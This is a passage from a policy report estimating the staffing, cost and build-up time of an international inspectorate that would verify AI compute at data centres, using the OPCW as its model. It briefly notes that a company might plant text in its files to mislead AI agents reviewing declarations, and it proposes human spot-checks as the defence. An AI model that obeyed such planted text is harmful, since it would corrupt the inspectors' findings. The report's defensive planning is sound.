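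A permanent presence makes more sense at a few very large sites. The five largest on Epoch AI's list, all in the United States, have 28% of the IT power at the 99 sites. Stationing 30 people at each would take 250 employees and add about $50 million a year. The inspectors could then count chips very reliably, but they would still need instruments to learn what the chips were computing.

The table's worldwide total of 500 sites assumes that the compute missing from Epoch AI's list is in data centres of about 46 megawatts. A lower training cap would raise the number.

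#### Remote monitoring

Replacing three of the four annual visits with more instruments would save only 16%. The body would need fewer inspectors, but it would have to maintain twice as much equipment and hire an estimated 60 people to run a monitoring centre. It would also need another $200 million at the start.

The better argument for instruments is that they work between visits. Weekly inspections would have a good chance of coinciding with a 29-day run, but they would cost $1.9 billion a year. A trusted meter or network tap can monitor for the same run at a small fraction of that cost. Instruments also keep working when people cannot travel. The OPCW's industry inspections fell from 241 in 2019 to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic. But a host has months to study an unguarded device, so one visit a year may be too few to keep the instruments trustworthy.

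#### AI agents as analysts

AI agents could compare declarations, search satellite images and draft reports. They could also review mismatched shipments like the OPCW's, most of which have ordinary explanations, to find the few that do not. The table assumes that agents replace half the analysts, raise inspectors' time on site from 50 days to 60 by taking over paperwork, and use $5 million of computing a year.

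Using AI agents would save about $26 million, or 8%. The saving is small because analysts are only a tenth of the staff and agents cannot physically inspect hardware. It could grow if agents also took over much of the administration or built the model evaluations. The body would have to run the agents on its own machines, since they would read companies' secrets, and it should not rely on a model from a developer it is inspecting. A company might plant text in its files to mislead an agent, so people would have to recheck a random sample of the files the agents had cleared.

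AI agents may be more valuable for coverage than for savings. Good software could let a hundred analysts follow many more small data centres and chip sales, which would help them find hidden sites that routine visits never reach.

#### Pay

High salaries would affect the budget less than the difficulty of recruiting suggests. Paying $1 million a year for each of the 180 evaluators and engineers would add $108 million, much less than expanding from 200 sites to 500. Members might still find the salaries harder to accept than the extra sites, because the figure would appear beside individual posts and inspectors working alongside these specialists would cost a fifth as much.

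### How long it would take to build

A support unit could open within a year of a decision to fund it. The chip-counting body would need about two years, if members had already agreed on access and companies supplied chip registers. The full inspectorate would need at least four years. The OPCW's preparatory commission had four years for a smaller task, and the British institute took almost three years to hire its 200 people.

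Training could be the bottleneck. New OPCW inspectors take a mandatory 12-week course, and 11 of them joined in September 2024. At 11 per course, an AI body would need 29 courses to train 320 inspectors:

29 × 12 weeks = 348 weeks ≈ 6.7 years

If the AI body adopted the OPCW's seven-year limit on service, its first inspectors would be about to leave as the last ones qualified. The body would need to train classes of about 30 inspectors four times a year for three years, with instructors who had already inspected a data centre. Hardly anyone has inspected one for a treaty, so trial inspections would have to come first.

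After that, the classes could be smaller but would have to continue. If every inspector stayed seven years, 46 would leave each year. If they stayed three years, which may be more realistic for people with AI skills, 107 would leave each year and the body would have to keep its training school at nearly full size. The OPCW has rehired some former inspectors to keep their skills, and it records what departing inspectors know. An AI body could do both at little cost.

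Software can also take years to build. At the end of 2024, the OPCW had finished about 40% of a new system for handling industry declarations and expected the rest to take two more years. An AI body should have its declaration system working before it hires most of its inspectors, or they will spend their first year working with paper forms.

Data centres will keep growing while the body is being built up. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest site today, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much compute as about 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million in January 2028, less than halfway through a four-year build-up that started now. The body should be able to handle larger sites by checking random samples. More sites would be a bigger problem, so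 it ought to recalculate its staffing every year instead of following a hiring plan from 2026.

Governments could shorten the wait by paying for a preparatory team before they finish a treaty. The team could write the declaration forms, design the course and run trial visits at willing companies. The chip-counting body is also a natural first stage of the full one, because its inspectors, laboratory and chip register would carry over.

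### Compared with what the industry spends

At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the 99 listed data centres represent about $600 billion of investment. The full inspectorate's annual budget is about 0.06% of that, but it is fairer to compare it with the annual cost of the equipment. Servers and networking make up about $410 billion of the total, or roughly $100 billion a year if they last four years. The inspectorate would cost about 0.3% of that annual figure, and keeping 30 people permanently at each of the 200 sites would cost a little over 2%. The real shares are smaller, because the list covers less than half of the world's AI compute.

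The start-up money, $1.13 billion including the cash reserve, looks small compared with the cost of a large data centre. It would build about 30 megawatts of data centre capacity, while Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts.

If members paid by the chip, an annual budget of $340 million would come to about $17 for each of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted. Servers and networking cost roughly $26,000 per chip at Epoch AI's rate. The industry could easily absorb the charge, but foreign ministries would find it much harder to pay. OPCW members let the organisation's budget lose value to inflation for more than a decade before they approved an increase for 2024. Its €20 million shortfall this year is less than the price of one megawatt of data centre.
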